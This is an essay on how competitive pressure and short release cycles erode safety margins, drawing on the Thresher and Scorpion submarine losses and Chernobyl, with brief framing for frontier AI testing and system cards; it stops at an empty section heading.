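# Permanent rush in technology development: how races and fast release cycles wear away safety margins

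## What a permanent rush is and how to recognise one

An organisation is in a permanent rush when it is always short of time, so safety work it once skipped as an exception is never resumed. Researchers trace some accidents at shipping lines, railways, chemical plants and space agencies partly to this pressure. The same pressure may now affect companies that build artificial intelligence, which compete closely and release new models every few months.

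"Permanent rush" is a plain description, not an established technical term, and it has no settled author. Safety researchers have names for parts of the pattern, such as normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a departure from the standard because nothing has gone wrong yet.

*Production Pressures* (Carayon, 2007) describes a routine hospital case that had most of the features of a permanent rush. A 65-year-old man came in for electroconvulsive therapy, which he had already had dozens of times. The anaesthetist on duty had called in sick. The service had no arrangement for covering absences and rarely cancelled a case, so it asked a colleague who was already supervising three nurse anaesthetists in surgery. He objected, then gave in. In his hurry he took the wrong vial from the refrigerator and gave the patient a longer-acting muscle relaxant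 than he intended, and the patient did not wake when he should have. Staff supported the patient's breathing with a bag and mask and reversed the drug after about half an hour. He came to no lasting harm.

*Production pressure* is pressure to deliver output or meet a date, whether it comes from a rival, a plan, a budget or a customer. That morning it came from a waiting patient. A *safeguard* is any test, inspection, device, rule or review that helps prevent or limit harm. The bag and mask were a safeguard, and a second look at the label would have been another. The *safety margin* is the distance between how people run a system and the point at which it fails, and it includes spare time, spare strength and independent checks. A spare anaesthetist would have added to the margin, but the hospital had none, so after one absence the patient's safety depended on a rushed man picking the right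 vial.

Some safeguards are easier for a manager to cut than others. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the psychologist James Reason separates hard defences, such as automatic shutdowns and physical barriers, from soft ones, which consist of procedures, training, drills and the operators themselves. A manager who wants to save an afternoon can shorten a drill with one email, but would not remove a containment wall.

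### Temporary and permanent

Hurry is not in itself a sign of trouble. Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), which draws on more than a dozen case studies of firms in industries from semiconductors to oil, describes a production line that breaks down while an important customer waits. The manager sensibly gets the line running and pushes for overtime until the shipment is out, rather than sending the crew on a reliability course. Afterwards he should return to maintenance and make up the hours the crew lost. In the firms studied, this usually did not happen, and "what starts as a temporary emphasis on working harder quickly becomes routine."

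Whether a rush is permanent depends on what happens after the deadline. If a team skips a review to meet a date in March and holds it in April, the rush was temporary and the old standard has returned. If the team also skips the April review to meet a June date, and by autumn nobody puts a review in the plan, the rush has become permanent. People on that team may not even feel hurried, and anyone who joined in the summer will think the short schedule is normal. Repenning and Sterman mostly studied productivity and quality, so applying their finding to accidents is an extrapolation, though a small one where the neglected work is maintenance.

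The hurry has three usual sources. The first is a rival who may be about to finish first, in which case the organisation does not control the date. The second is a date fixed by a budget year, a contract or a politician's promise, which somebody set and could in principle move. The third is a release cycle so short that the next deadline is already pressing when people finish with the last one. A short cycle can make a rush permanent without any emergency, because the team has no slack month in which to restore what it dropped. The sources also mix, since a company that fears a rival will plan for earlier dates, and the people who work to the plan may see only the dates.

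They look much alike from the shop floor. *Safety Culture Threat*, a discussion sheet for work teams from the Canada Energy Regulator (CER), lists the signs of production pressure: deadlines based on overly optimistic assumptions, frequent overruns, leaders who grow less strict about procedures when work falls behind, and shortcuts that staff must take to meet the deadline. It also includes a gradual loss of safety margins, which is much harder to notice than an overrun.

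### Why safeguards go first

When time runs short, safeguards are likely candidates for cutting, because the time they take is immediate and certain, while nobody can point to the accidents they prevent. Reason borrows a phrase from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called safety a "dynamic non-event". Safe outcomes give people nothing to notice, so they presume that nothing is happening and that nothing will happen if they carry on as before.

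A hypothetical example shows how tempting it is to drop a test. Suppose a one-week test catches a serious fault that occurs in one release out of fifty. A team that drops the test saves a week on every release. The chance that it has never shipped the fault is still 82% after ten releases and 67% after twenty. Most teams with such a clean record would conclude from experience that the test was a waste of time.

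Shortcuts look safer than they are when their harm is delayed. Repenning and Sterman describe a "grace period" in which supervisors who put off preventive maintenance get more output and lower costs, before the machines wear and break down. Several layers of defence lengthen the grace period. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out that where defences overlap, a breach of one has no immediate, visible effect because the others still hold. He expected such defences to decay steadily wherever pressure to save costs dominates. Each person's shortcut is harmless only if nobody elsewhere has taken one, and no one is in a position to check.

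People may not learn even from a close call. In an experiment reported in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, participants, including NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure, or a near-miss that avoided failure only by chance. They rated the manager who had the near-miss about as highly as the successful one. People don't notice smaller compromises at all. According to Hollnagel in *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences*, people trade thoroughness for efficiency all day long and stop paying attention to these trades because the trades help the work go well.

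Cutting a check is not always a mistake, because some checks are useless. Rasmussen thought that working close to a known boundary may be safer than working with excessive margins, which tend to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. The disappearance of a check is therefore weak evidence until we know why it disappeared and what it would have caught.

### Four questions

Four questions help to tell a permanent rush from bad luck, ordinary haste or neglect:

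1. Is there a record of time pressure, and where did the pressure come from?
2. Did the organisation cut, shorten or postpone a named safeguard because of it?
3. Did the missing safeguard contribute to the harm?
4. Did the practice persist over several cycles?

The safeguard needs to be named because the complaint that safety was neglected fits almost any failed project. Someone can check a specific claim, such as that a firm cancelled its second inspection to save nine days. The question about harm is the hardest because answering it means working out what would have happened if the safeguard had been in place. It is also somewhat separate from the others, since an organisation can show the pressure, the cut and the persistence for years without having an accident.

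The hospital case fits the description only moderately well. The time pressure and its source are clear, but the service had never had a plan for covering absences, so it did not drop one. Carayon thinks it reasonable to blame the error partly on the stress, because the anaesthetist had never made this mistake before, though she concedes that causality is difficult to prove. One bad morning is also very little evidence of persistent pressure. She cites a survey in which 49% of anaesthetists had seen a colleague under pressure to work in a way they considered unsafe, which suggests that such mornings are common in the profession but does not show that they were common at this hospital.

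The question about time pressure is needed because safeguards can also erode when nobody is rushed. Reason recounts that between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, British sailors polished the watertight doors of their warships until the doors no longer kept out water. Steam had replaced sail, leaving crews with too little to do, and captains won promotion by keeping their ships shiny.

### The trouble with learning from accidents

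Most of what outsiders know about hurried organisations comes from accident inquiries, whose readers already know the ending. This invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's classic experiments on this bias. He gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 campaign between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Others read it with a final sentence that stated one of four possible outcomes, often a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

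Students whose text had no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those whose text ended in a British victory gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and knowing the outcome raised the estimate in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. It also changed which facts they thought mattered. Students who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, but those who believed the British had lost thought it much less relevant.

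Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and a mean effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. These results make the strength of this well-known bias less certain, but the bias is still a good reason to prefer documents from before an accident to recollections from after it. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, gives the example of workers who take a short cut across a vehicle route hundreds of times unharmed and may even be praised for saving time. People call the short cut "the cause" only after someone dies.

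Choosing cases by how they turned out, known as selecting on the dependent variable, is just as misleading. *The perils of outcome-based analysis* (2024) illustrates the error with lottery winners. Even if most winners pick their birthdays, that is no reason to pick birthdays, because for each such winner there may be 20 million losers who did the same. Similarly, if nine in ten projects in an industry are rushed, about nine in ten accidents will involve rushed projects even if rushing does no harm. To find out whether it does, investigators would have to count the rushed projects that ended well, which they seldom examine.

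Some fields, such as commercial aviation, have very few accidents to count. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) remarks that people who learn only from rare events learn only rarely. One remedy it offers, taken from organisational research, is to treat a single event as a detailed story instead of one data point. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, examined how organisations do this and saw a tension between agreeing on what an event meant and getting the history right. A detailed story can make it credible that hurry led to harm in one place, but finding out how often it does so requires comparing fast and slow projects.

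Other possible explanations are poor design, ignorance and weak oversight. Rasmussen's diagram of the factors behind the capsizing of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge in 1987 includes time pressure from the company's operations managers. It also has more than a dozen other entries, among them the ship's stability, the design of the berths and excess passenger numbers. The people who made the decisions involved worked in different departments and could not see the whole situation. Rasmussen also noted that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate rules, so rules can fall behind a fast-moving technology even if no one cuts safety margins.

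These explanations do not exclude a rush, and competition can contribute to several of them at once. Dates help to separate them, since time pressure cannot have caused a design flaw that existed before it. It also helps to establish what managers knew. Reason argued that even a well-run organisation will always miss some gaps in a complex system, and that the important difference lies in what managers do about the gaps they know of. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds in their Singapore office's dealings remained unaccounted for, so ignorance cannot explain the delay in dealing with the books. The group treasurer later admitted that there was no excuse for not putting the books first, "but there was always something else more pressing".

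### Terms for the AI cases

A *frontier model* is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. *Pre-deployment testing* checks a model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before it goes into use. The developer reports the tests and their results in a *system card*, which some companies call a model card. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) names the frameworks of three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and notes that many such frameworks consider the use of AI for catastrophic cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm.

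The tests are safeguards, like a ship's inspection, but it is harder for outsiders to find out whether they were done. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures, testing procedures and governance for others to verify their claims. Investigators can demand the maintenance log after a shipwreck, but after a model release the public has mainly what the company chose to publish. If a test is missing from the system card, the developer may have skipped it, or run it and left it out.

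## USS Thresher and USS Scorpion: safety work postponed to keep submarines at sea

The US Navy lost the nuclear-powered submarines USS *Thresher* in April 1963, with 129 people aboard, and USS *Scorpion* in May 1968, with 99. Between the two losses, the Navy set up a safety programme, found that the extra work kept its submarines in the shipyard too long, and sent the *Scorpion* back to sea with part of that work undone. Many of the memoranda about this were written before the *Scorpion* sank, so hindsight cannot have influenced them.

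### The loss of the Thresher

The *Thresher* was the first of a new class. Published estimates put her test depth, the greatest depth at which the Navy meant to operate her, at 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for earlier designs. A volunteer research team cites these estimates in its review of the inquiry's papers for the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association for naval professionals. In 1962 the *Thresher* entered Portsmouth Naval Shipyard for nine months of repairs and alterations. She sank off Cape Cod on 10 April 1963, on her first deep dive afterwards.

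The *Thresher* carried seawater through its hull in pipes with about 3,000 joints, each sealed with a silver alloy and exposed to full sea pressure. A badly bonded joint could pass an ordinary pressure test, but an ultrasonic test that could find such joints became available in early 1962. That August the Bureau of Ships, which oversaw submarine design and repair, told Portsmouth to use it on the *Thresher*'s old joints. Inspectors tested 145 of them, on what Sullivan told Congress was a "not-to-delay vessel basis" (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). Fourteen per cent fell short of the standard. If the untested joints were no better, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad joints.

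After November 1962 the shipyard's managers decided against further testing, which would have meant stripping insulation from more pipes. In the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963), the court criticised their judgement and thought the failure rate alone had called for more action. There had been other warnings. In November 1960 a five-inch joint failed on the submarine *Barbel* at about 650 feet. Portsmouth had also tested joints on the *Skipjack*, found more than a fifth of them below standard, and told neither the Bureau nor the submarine command.

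The tests stopped partly because more of them would have delayed the submarine's return to the fleet. Many senior officers also thought further testing was unnecessary, believing that a joint which had survived more than 40 trips to test depth must be sound, even though inspectors were rejecting one joint in seven. Captain John Guerry of the shipyard told the court that his people had tested joints on the *Skipjack* without recording which was which, but on the *Thresher* they had to identify each one, and they "let paperwork bog them down".

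The court thought the disaster probably began when water entered the engine room through an opening two to five inches across. An electrical fault then shut down the reactor, and the submarine could no longer use its engines to rise. The crew could still try to blow ballast, which means forcing compressed air into the ballast tanks to push out seawater and make the boat lighter. The system for this was weak and prone to freezing. When the court ordered a long test on a sister ship at the pier, ice formed on strainers in the air pipes and choked the flow. Until then, the Navy had tested such systems only for a few seconds at shallow depth.

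The crew were also poorly prepared. In a flooding drill at the pier they took twenty minutes to isolate a leak, and the chief engineer asked for more drills but did not get them. The captain and his deputy had taken over in January and had never operated a deep-diving boat of this kind. Their plan for the dive did not include operating the sea valves at intermediate depths on the way down, and nobody above them reviewed it.

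While Portsmouth worked on the *Thresher*, it was also building five submarines, converting one and overhauling five. Over four years the Navy's annual shipbuilding programme had grown from about $2.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while the ceiling on civilian staff at the Bureau's Washington office had fallen from 3,800 to 3,100. This production pressure came from the overall workload and the limits on staff rather than from a single deadline.

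The bad joint remains a hypothesis. The court listed it as one of several possible sources of flooding and warned that conjecture might come to be taken as fact. Its report came a year before searchers photographed the wreck. A later article for the U.S. Naval Institute argues that major flooding was unlikely, partly because an acoustic analyst who briefed the court had not found the strong sounds he would have expected from it. If so, the abandoned joint tests matter less, and the ballast system and the procedures matter more. The record shows that time pressure helped cut the tests short, but not that leaving them unfinished caused the sinking.

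### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, in June 1963, less than two months after the sinking. Sullivan, whose office set the technical requirements, described the mature program in his testimony. The Navy amended the original rules 37 times in their first eleven years, so not everything he described applied in the 1960s.

SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Engineers draw a boundary around every structure, system and component that matters for either purpose, and the rules apply to everything inside it. Other safety programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

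When a yard replaces a seawater valve, the job instructions already include the SUBSAFE requirements. The yard must show that the valve is made of the correct material, with checks from the purchase contract through arrival inspection and storage to installation. Before anyone opens the boundary, a written procedure has to identify the work and the standard it must meet. The people who authorise, do and certify the work all sign their names. Welding and pressure tests produce more records, which independent reviewers check and which stay on file for the life of the submarine. Auditors then sample the records and the installed parts.

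The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence, and even a perfect weld fails certification without them. Sullivan told the committee that without this evidence "there is no basis for certification, no matter who did the work".

After major work, a programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. Representatives of the technical authority, which sets the engineering standards, and the SUBSAFE office, which runs the audits, must attend and agree. Any participant can stop the process until the problem is resolved. If the official approves, the submarine goes on sea trials, but it needs a second review before it may operate without restriction. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule as well as compliance, but only the technical authority can waive a standard.

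In the 1960s the programme was slow and expensive. The Navy ordered its yards to check and replace piping in more than 80 submarines, reweld suspect joints, strengthen the ballast blow systems and fit emergency valves to shut off seawater. By about 1967 it had spent more than $500 million and needed at least $200 million more, according to a history of the *Scorpion* from the U.S. Naval Institute. The *Scorpion*'s first overhaul, most of which came before the new rules, took ten and a half months, while a standard overhaul a few years later took almost two years. Bowdoin College's course page *The USS Scorpion* gives an increase from 9 months to 36, but that figure is best treated as unsourced.

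### A short overhaul for the Scorpion

The *Scorpion* was in the Charleston yard, with her overhaul nearly finished, when the SUBSAFE orders arrived. Workers inspected her hull and replaced many welds, but they had no authority to install the emergency shutoff valves. The yard built an interim emergency blow system, but the Navy's ship systems command judged it unsuitable and ordered the yard to disconnect it. The Navy put off the valves and the blow system until her next overhaul, planned for 1967, and limited her depth to 500 feet instead of 700.

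By 1966 the time that submarines spent in overhaul had become a problem. In March the commander of the *Scorpion*'s squadron told Vice Admiral Arnold Schade, head of the Atlantic submarine force, that it was causing "acute political embarrassment". He blamed poor planning, a shortage of skilled workers and the amount of SUBSAFE work, and predicted that the *Scorpion*'s next overhaul would be the longest yet. On 17 June the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral D. L. McDonald, told the fleet commanders that he had asked for a trial of a shorter overhaul on the *Scorpion* and one other boat. He formally approved the *Scorpion*'s participation on 20 July. Another officer had already written that the concept's success depended "essentially on the results of our first case at hand: Scorpion", and mentioned the "mute skepticism" of many colleagues.

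McDonald's successor, Admiral Thomas Moorer, wrote to a congressman in September 1967 that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes led the Navy to defer safety items to a later overhaul. According to the part of the letter reproduced in the Congressional Record (1999), a submarine in this position received a minimum package of safety work and a certificate for a shallower depth than her design allowed. The commitments were real, since the Navy was competing with the Soviet fleet while fighting in Vietnam. But the Navy now postponed the *Scorpion*'s missing safety work again, having already moved it from 1964 to 1967. By April 1968 it did not expect to certify her fully until 1974.

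The overhaul lasted from February to October 1967. *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)*, the official ship history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, calls it an "extended overhaul". Another submarine, the *Skate*, had taken up so much of the yard's labour that a repair ship and the *Scorpion*'s own crew did most of the yard workers' usual work. In late 1965 an ultrasonic inspection had found 317 defects inside the hull's welds. The Navy planned to repeat the inspection during this overhaul but cancelled it. Engineers who later studied the wreck thought the hull had been in very good condition, so cancelling the inspection probably did no harm.

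People often repeat that this overhaul cost a seventh of the usual price, a ratio that is plausible but only partly traceable. The *Scorpion*'s bill of about $3.2 million, including $2.3 million for the reactor, comes from naval records. For the usual price of more than $20 million, the U.S. Naval Institute's history cites newspaper articles and a Navy memorandum of May 1968. The same memorandum shows a smaller gap in labour, with 23,000 man-days for the *Scorpion* against 40,000 for the *Skipjack*, which received the full SUBSAFE package. The claim that submarines spent about 40% of their time undergoing reconditioning supposedly comes from a Navy study, but the history cites only a *Houston Chronicle* article for it.

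In February 1968 the *Scorpion* left for the Mediterranean as a last-minute replacement for a submarine that had been in a collision. She had 109 outstanding repair orders and lacked both a working emergency blow system and the new shutoff valves. Many of the crew called her the "Scrapiron". In March her captain, Francis Slattery, asked for urgent repairs and warned that another year's delay could seriously jeopardise her readiness. By then, leaking valves had restricted her to a depth of 300 feet.

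Officers disagreed about how much the missing blow system mattered. Captain Jared Clarke, Scorpion's squadron commander when she was lost, told the court of inquiry that her other blow systems were more than adequate for her operating depths. His argument is partly persuasive, because a shallower submarine is under less water pressure and has less distance to climb. The court accepted it and described her ability to recover from flooding as excellent. Two men who had left the ship on 16 May also reported no serious defects. But no evidence shows that the court considered letters in which crewmen who later died had complained about her condition. In April, Clarke had also urged the Navy to think carefully about the work that short overhauls left out.

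The first two of the four questions have clear answers here. Officers recorded the pressure to shorten overhauls, and the Navy postponed specific safety work because of it.

### What sank her

The *Scorpion* reported her position on 21 May 1968 and was due in Norfolk on the 27th. Underwater microphones picked up the sounds of her destruction on the 22nd. In late October a research ship found the wreck more than 10,000 feet down, about 400 miles southwest of the Azores.

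A Soviet attack is the least likely of the main explanations. The *Scorpion* had been watching a group of Soviet ships near the Canary Islands, and a newspaper series in 1998 suggested that the spy John Walker had told the Soviets about its movements. But the wreck lay hundreds of miles from those ships. Photographs show no sign of a torpedo hit or collision, the Navy's listening system recorded no torpedo explosion nearby, and American intelligence noticed no unusual Soviet radio traffic.

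The scientist John Craven, who led the first technical study, thought that one of Scorpion's own torpedoes had exploded. His group concluded from the recordings that she was heading east, away from home, at the first explosion. They suggested that she had turned sharply to disarm a torpedo that had started up by accident. A similar accident had happened aboard in December 1967, when the crew ejected the torpedo in time. Craven also argued that the torpedo room must have flooded early, because it had not collapsed under pressure. But photographs of the wreck show no torpedo damage inside or out, and searchers identified nothing from the torpedo room in the debris. An article for the Naval Submarine League discusses a variant in which the torpedo's battery exploded instead of its warhead.

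Schade favoured the explanation that water came in through the trash-disposal unit, a tube in the galley that opened to the sea. A former second-in-command agreed, and recalled that the unit had let in water before. A new latch for it was one of the 109 outstanding repairs. The submarine's periscope and antennas were up, which fits an accident near the surface, and the identifiable debris came from the compartment that held the galley. The Navy's Structural Analysis Group, which reviewed the wreck evidence in 1969 and 1970, thought that even minor flooding could have started the events that led to her loss. But it found no sign of massive flooding in the photographs, and concluded that neither the engine room nor the galley's compartment had filled completely before she passed the depth at which her hull would fail.

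The Structural Analysis Group considered an explosion of the main battery most likely. Something had torn the covers off the battery cells from the inside, and fragments of the battery's flash arrestors had hit them at high speed. The group acknowledged, however, that the collapse of the hull might have caused this damage. In *Why the USS SCORPION (SSN-589) Was Lost on 22 May 1968*, a letter to the Navy, Rule (2010) adds acoustic evidence of two small explosions inside the hull, half a second apart, about 22 minutes before it collapsed at 1,530 feet. He argues that these left the hull intact but the crew unable to control their depth. The court judged a battery explosion possible but not probable, and its investigators noted that the battery had tested at 106% of capacity in January. An article for the Naval Submarine League accepts the explosion but concedes that many factors would have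 had to combine for hydrogen to build up to a dangerous level.

Much of the disagreement is about which sound marks the start of the accident. Craven's group took the first loud sound to be an exploding torpedo. Schade and Rule took the loud sounds to be the hull collapsing, and Rule's theory depends on much fainter sounds from 22 minutes earlier.

The court could not establish the cause, even after it reconvened with photographs of the wreck. The third question therefore remains open, and the answer depends on which theory of the loss is right. If the submarine flooded near the surface, the missing valves, the blow system and the unrepaired latch could all have mattered. Torpedo and battery accidents are mostly outside SUBSAFE's purpose, though a stronger blow system might conceivably have saved a crew with some minutes left. Two claims go further than the evidence allows. The U.S. Naval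 Institute's history gives the Navy's failure to learn from the *Thresher* as the most likely cause, and Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have mitigated.

### SUBSAFE's later record

After the loss, the Navy quietly dropped the reduced overhaul, which interrupted the pattern in the fourth question. The Navy had postponed the *Scorpion*'s safety work through two overhauls, but the new short overhaul did not become routine.

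From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. From then until Sullivan's testimony in 2003 it lost only the *Scorpion*, which had never received full certification. At the old rate it would have lost about thirteen. Boats and training also changed over those decades, so SUBSAFE probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of component failures led the Navy to review the whole SUBSAFE programme, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 added urgency. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat standards as goals. In 1963 the *Thresher* court had found the same habit at the Portsmouth yard, which in some cases used building specifications as goals rather than requirements. In 1985 the Navy had already given independence to the office that audits SUBSAFE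 work. Its compulsory annual training also covers the *Thresher*, and staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The SUBSAFE programme can resist schedule pressure mainly because a manager who is running late cannot overrule the people who object. Requiring records also helps, since a manager can't make up for a missing test by arguing. In 1966, though, the Navy could send a submarine to sea without full certification if it limited her depth. The power to refuse certification therefore didn't protect crews whose submarines could sail without it.

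Using the veto well also requires enough qualified engineers. Sullivan told the committee that mandatory staff cuts had left him worried about whether the Navy could support and oversee submarine construction and maintenance in the near future.

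## Chernobyl: production targets, an unfinished test and a reactor with little margin

The fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, during a safety test that the plant should have completed before putting the reactor into service more than two years earlier. Within months, about thirty people had died from the explosion or acute radiation sickness. The US Navy shortened its submarine overhauls partly because it was competing with the Soviet fleet. Chernobyl had no such rival, so the accident helps show whether a permanent rush can develop without one.

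The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published two reports on the causes. The second, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), is usually called INSAG-7, after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group that wrote it. It includes a 1991 investigation by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

### The reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons so that they split more uranium, and water flowing through about 1,660 channels carries off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs far fewer, which leaves more neutrons to split uranium. Steam therefore speeds up the chain reaction, an effect called a positive void coefficient. In normal operation other effects outweighed this one, but on the night of the accident they did not, so rising power produced more steam, which raised the power further.

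Engineers compare such changes with β, the small share of neutrons that fission releases after a delay. These late neutrons keep the reaction slow enough to control, but an increase of more than one β makes it too fast to control. According to INSAG, losing all the cooling water changed the reaction by about −2β in a fresh core, but by +4β to +5β in a core with the usual mix of older fuel. The designers had calculated that the reactor would shut itself down after such a loss, so they did not study how to stop it.

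The coefficient grew partly because staff removed extra neutron absorbers from the core over time, so that the fuel could stay in longer and be used more economically. A fresh core held about 240 of these absorbers, and by April 1986 Unit 4 had one left.

That left the control rods. Operators raise these neutron-absorbing rods to increase power. The operating reactivity margin measures how much rod absorption remains in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. At full power the rules required a margin of 26 to 30 rods. Operating below 26 required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down at once. But the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes, and no alarm sounded when the margin was too low. The operators thought the margin was for spreading power evenly through the core,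 and nobody had told them that it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work.

The shutdown depended on this margin because of how the control rods were built. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. During a shutdown, the descending graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction in the lower core could strengthen before the absorber arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to insert fully. In later calculations, a shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods weakened the reaction strongly, but one with a margin of 7 strengthened it for the first eight seconds.

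An early design from 1965 had absorbers seven metres long, the full height of the core, and 68 emergency rods. In the reactors the Soviet Union built, most absorbers were five metres long, and Unit 4 had 24 emergency rods.

### Into service without the test

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the cooling pumps need electricity. If the outside supply fails, the backup diesel generators take a while to start. The RBMK's designers meant to cover part of this delay with power from the turbine, which keeps spinning for a time after its steam is cut off.

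Engineers tried this at Chernobyl's Unit 3 in 1982, but the current did not last long enough. Unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without its own test, although the Shteynberg commission thought such a test should have been among the checks before commercial operation. Engineers tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985. The power still fell too quickly in 1985, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account, and the 1986 test was meant to try out new voltage regulators.

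A common explanation for the December start-up is that managers were rushing to meet the year's plan. This is plausible in an economy run on annual targets, but neither INSAG nor the commission mentions a year-end deadline. Managers may instead have thought the test could wait, since the turbine's leftover power mattered only in a rare emergency.

The evidence of production pressure in general is better. In 1966 the Soviet government approved a plan for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, of which RBMKs were to supply 8. Planners compared three types of reactor for Chernobyl, and the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries chose a gas-cooled design in 1968, but switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. In 1991 the commission wrote that electricity output had always come first in Soviet nuclear power, and that rewards and penalties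 encouraged plant staff to favour output when it conflicted with safety. The commission did not support this general judgement with particular targets or bonuses at Chernobyl.

The designers also had plenty of warning about the rods. In late 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that lowering the rods could strengthen the reaction. According to the commission, the start-up of Chernobyl's Unit 4 showed the same effect. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the design, warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might strengthen the reaction. It expected closer analysis to find other dangerous situations.

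In February 1984 the institute that designed the reactor proposed that operators should fully raise no more than 150 of the control rods, of which Unit 4 had 211. The institute told every RBMK plant that it intended to introduce a limit, but nobody put one into the operating instructions. INSAG thought people had apparently assumed the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed limit was also weak, since it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

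Lack of time does not explain this failure well. A limit on raised rods required only a change to the instructions, and there were more than two years to make it. The designers announced their main corrections within about six weeks of the explosion. These included more absorbers in the core, a minimum margin of 30 rods instead of 15, and a rule that nearly all rods must stay at least 1.2 metres inside the core.

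### 25 and 26 April 1986

Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance on 25 April, and staff planned to run the test just beforehand, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The times below come from the Shteynberg commission, which reconstructed them from logs and computer records.

Operators began to lower the power at 01:06, with a margin of 31 rods. By 03:47 the reactor was at half power, and staff spent the morning measuring turbine vibrations. At 07:10 the margin was 13.2 rods, which required an immediate shutdown, but staff kept the reactor running. According to a note in the log, the computer program was leaving out twelve rods, so the reading was unreliable, and the instructions did not cover that situation. The commission nevertheless assumed that staff had broken the rule deliberately. Staff at the Leningrad plant had also run an RBMK reactor well below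 15 rods before an accident there in 1975.

At 14:00 the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system so that it would not flood the circuit during the test. At the same hour the controller of the Kiev power grid asked for a postponement. The commission did not record the reason, but a controller's job is to match supply to demand. The reactor ran at half power for another nine hours with the emergency cooling still disconnected.

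Staff resumed the power reduction at 23:10. The delay had moved the test from the afternoon to the middle of the night, and a new shift took over around midnight. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe this crew as inadequately prepared in *Organizational Risks*, part of their 2023 overview of catastrophic risks from AI. The commission did not include the shift change in its chronology, but it cited psychological research that found Chernobyl's staff fairly typical of Soviet nuclear plants.

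The delay may also have made the reactor less stable. After a reactor reduces power, xenon builds up in the core for some hours. Xenon absorbs neutrons, so operators have to raise rods to keep the reaction going. INSAG attributed the reactor's unstable state partly to the long period at half power. But the recorded margin had recovered from 16.8 rods at 15:20 to 26 at 23:10, which suggests that events after midnight mattered more.

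At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 megawatts, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another. Power fell to around 30 megawatts, in a reactor rated at 3,200. Why it fell so far is still unclear. More xenon then built up, and staff raised more rods to compensate. By 01:03 they had brought the power back to 200 megawatts but could not raise it further, although the test procedure called for 700.

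The staff went ahead anyway. INSAG criticized them most strongly for this decision, and thought they should have stopped the test while someone evaluated the change. Stopping might have meant waiting for another planned shutdown, and attempts in three earlier years had already failed. That would have been a reason to continue, but there is no record of their reasoning.

The operators started two extra pumps, which pushed the flow through some pumps above the permitted rate. At 01:22:30 the computer stored a set of readings. Specialists at another plant later used them to calculate a margin of eight rods, a figure nobody in the control room had at the time.

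At 01:23:04 staff cut off the steam to the turbine and the test began. For the next 36 seconds the flow of cooling water fell slowly, and nothing happened that required the operators to intervene. At 01:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency shutdown button. The commission could not establish why, though he may simply have been ending the test.

Three seconds later, alarms signalled that power was rising too fast. By 01:23:49, pressure in the space around the core indicated that at least one fuel channel had burst. That space's venting system could handle the steam from about two burst channels. If more burst, the pressure could lift the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, which would tear open the remaining channels. The log entry for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

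### From INSAG-1 to INSAG-7

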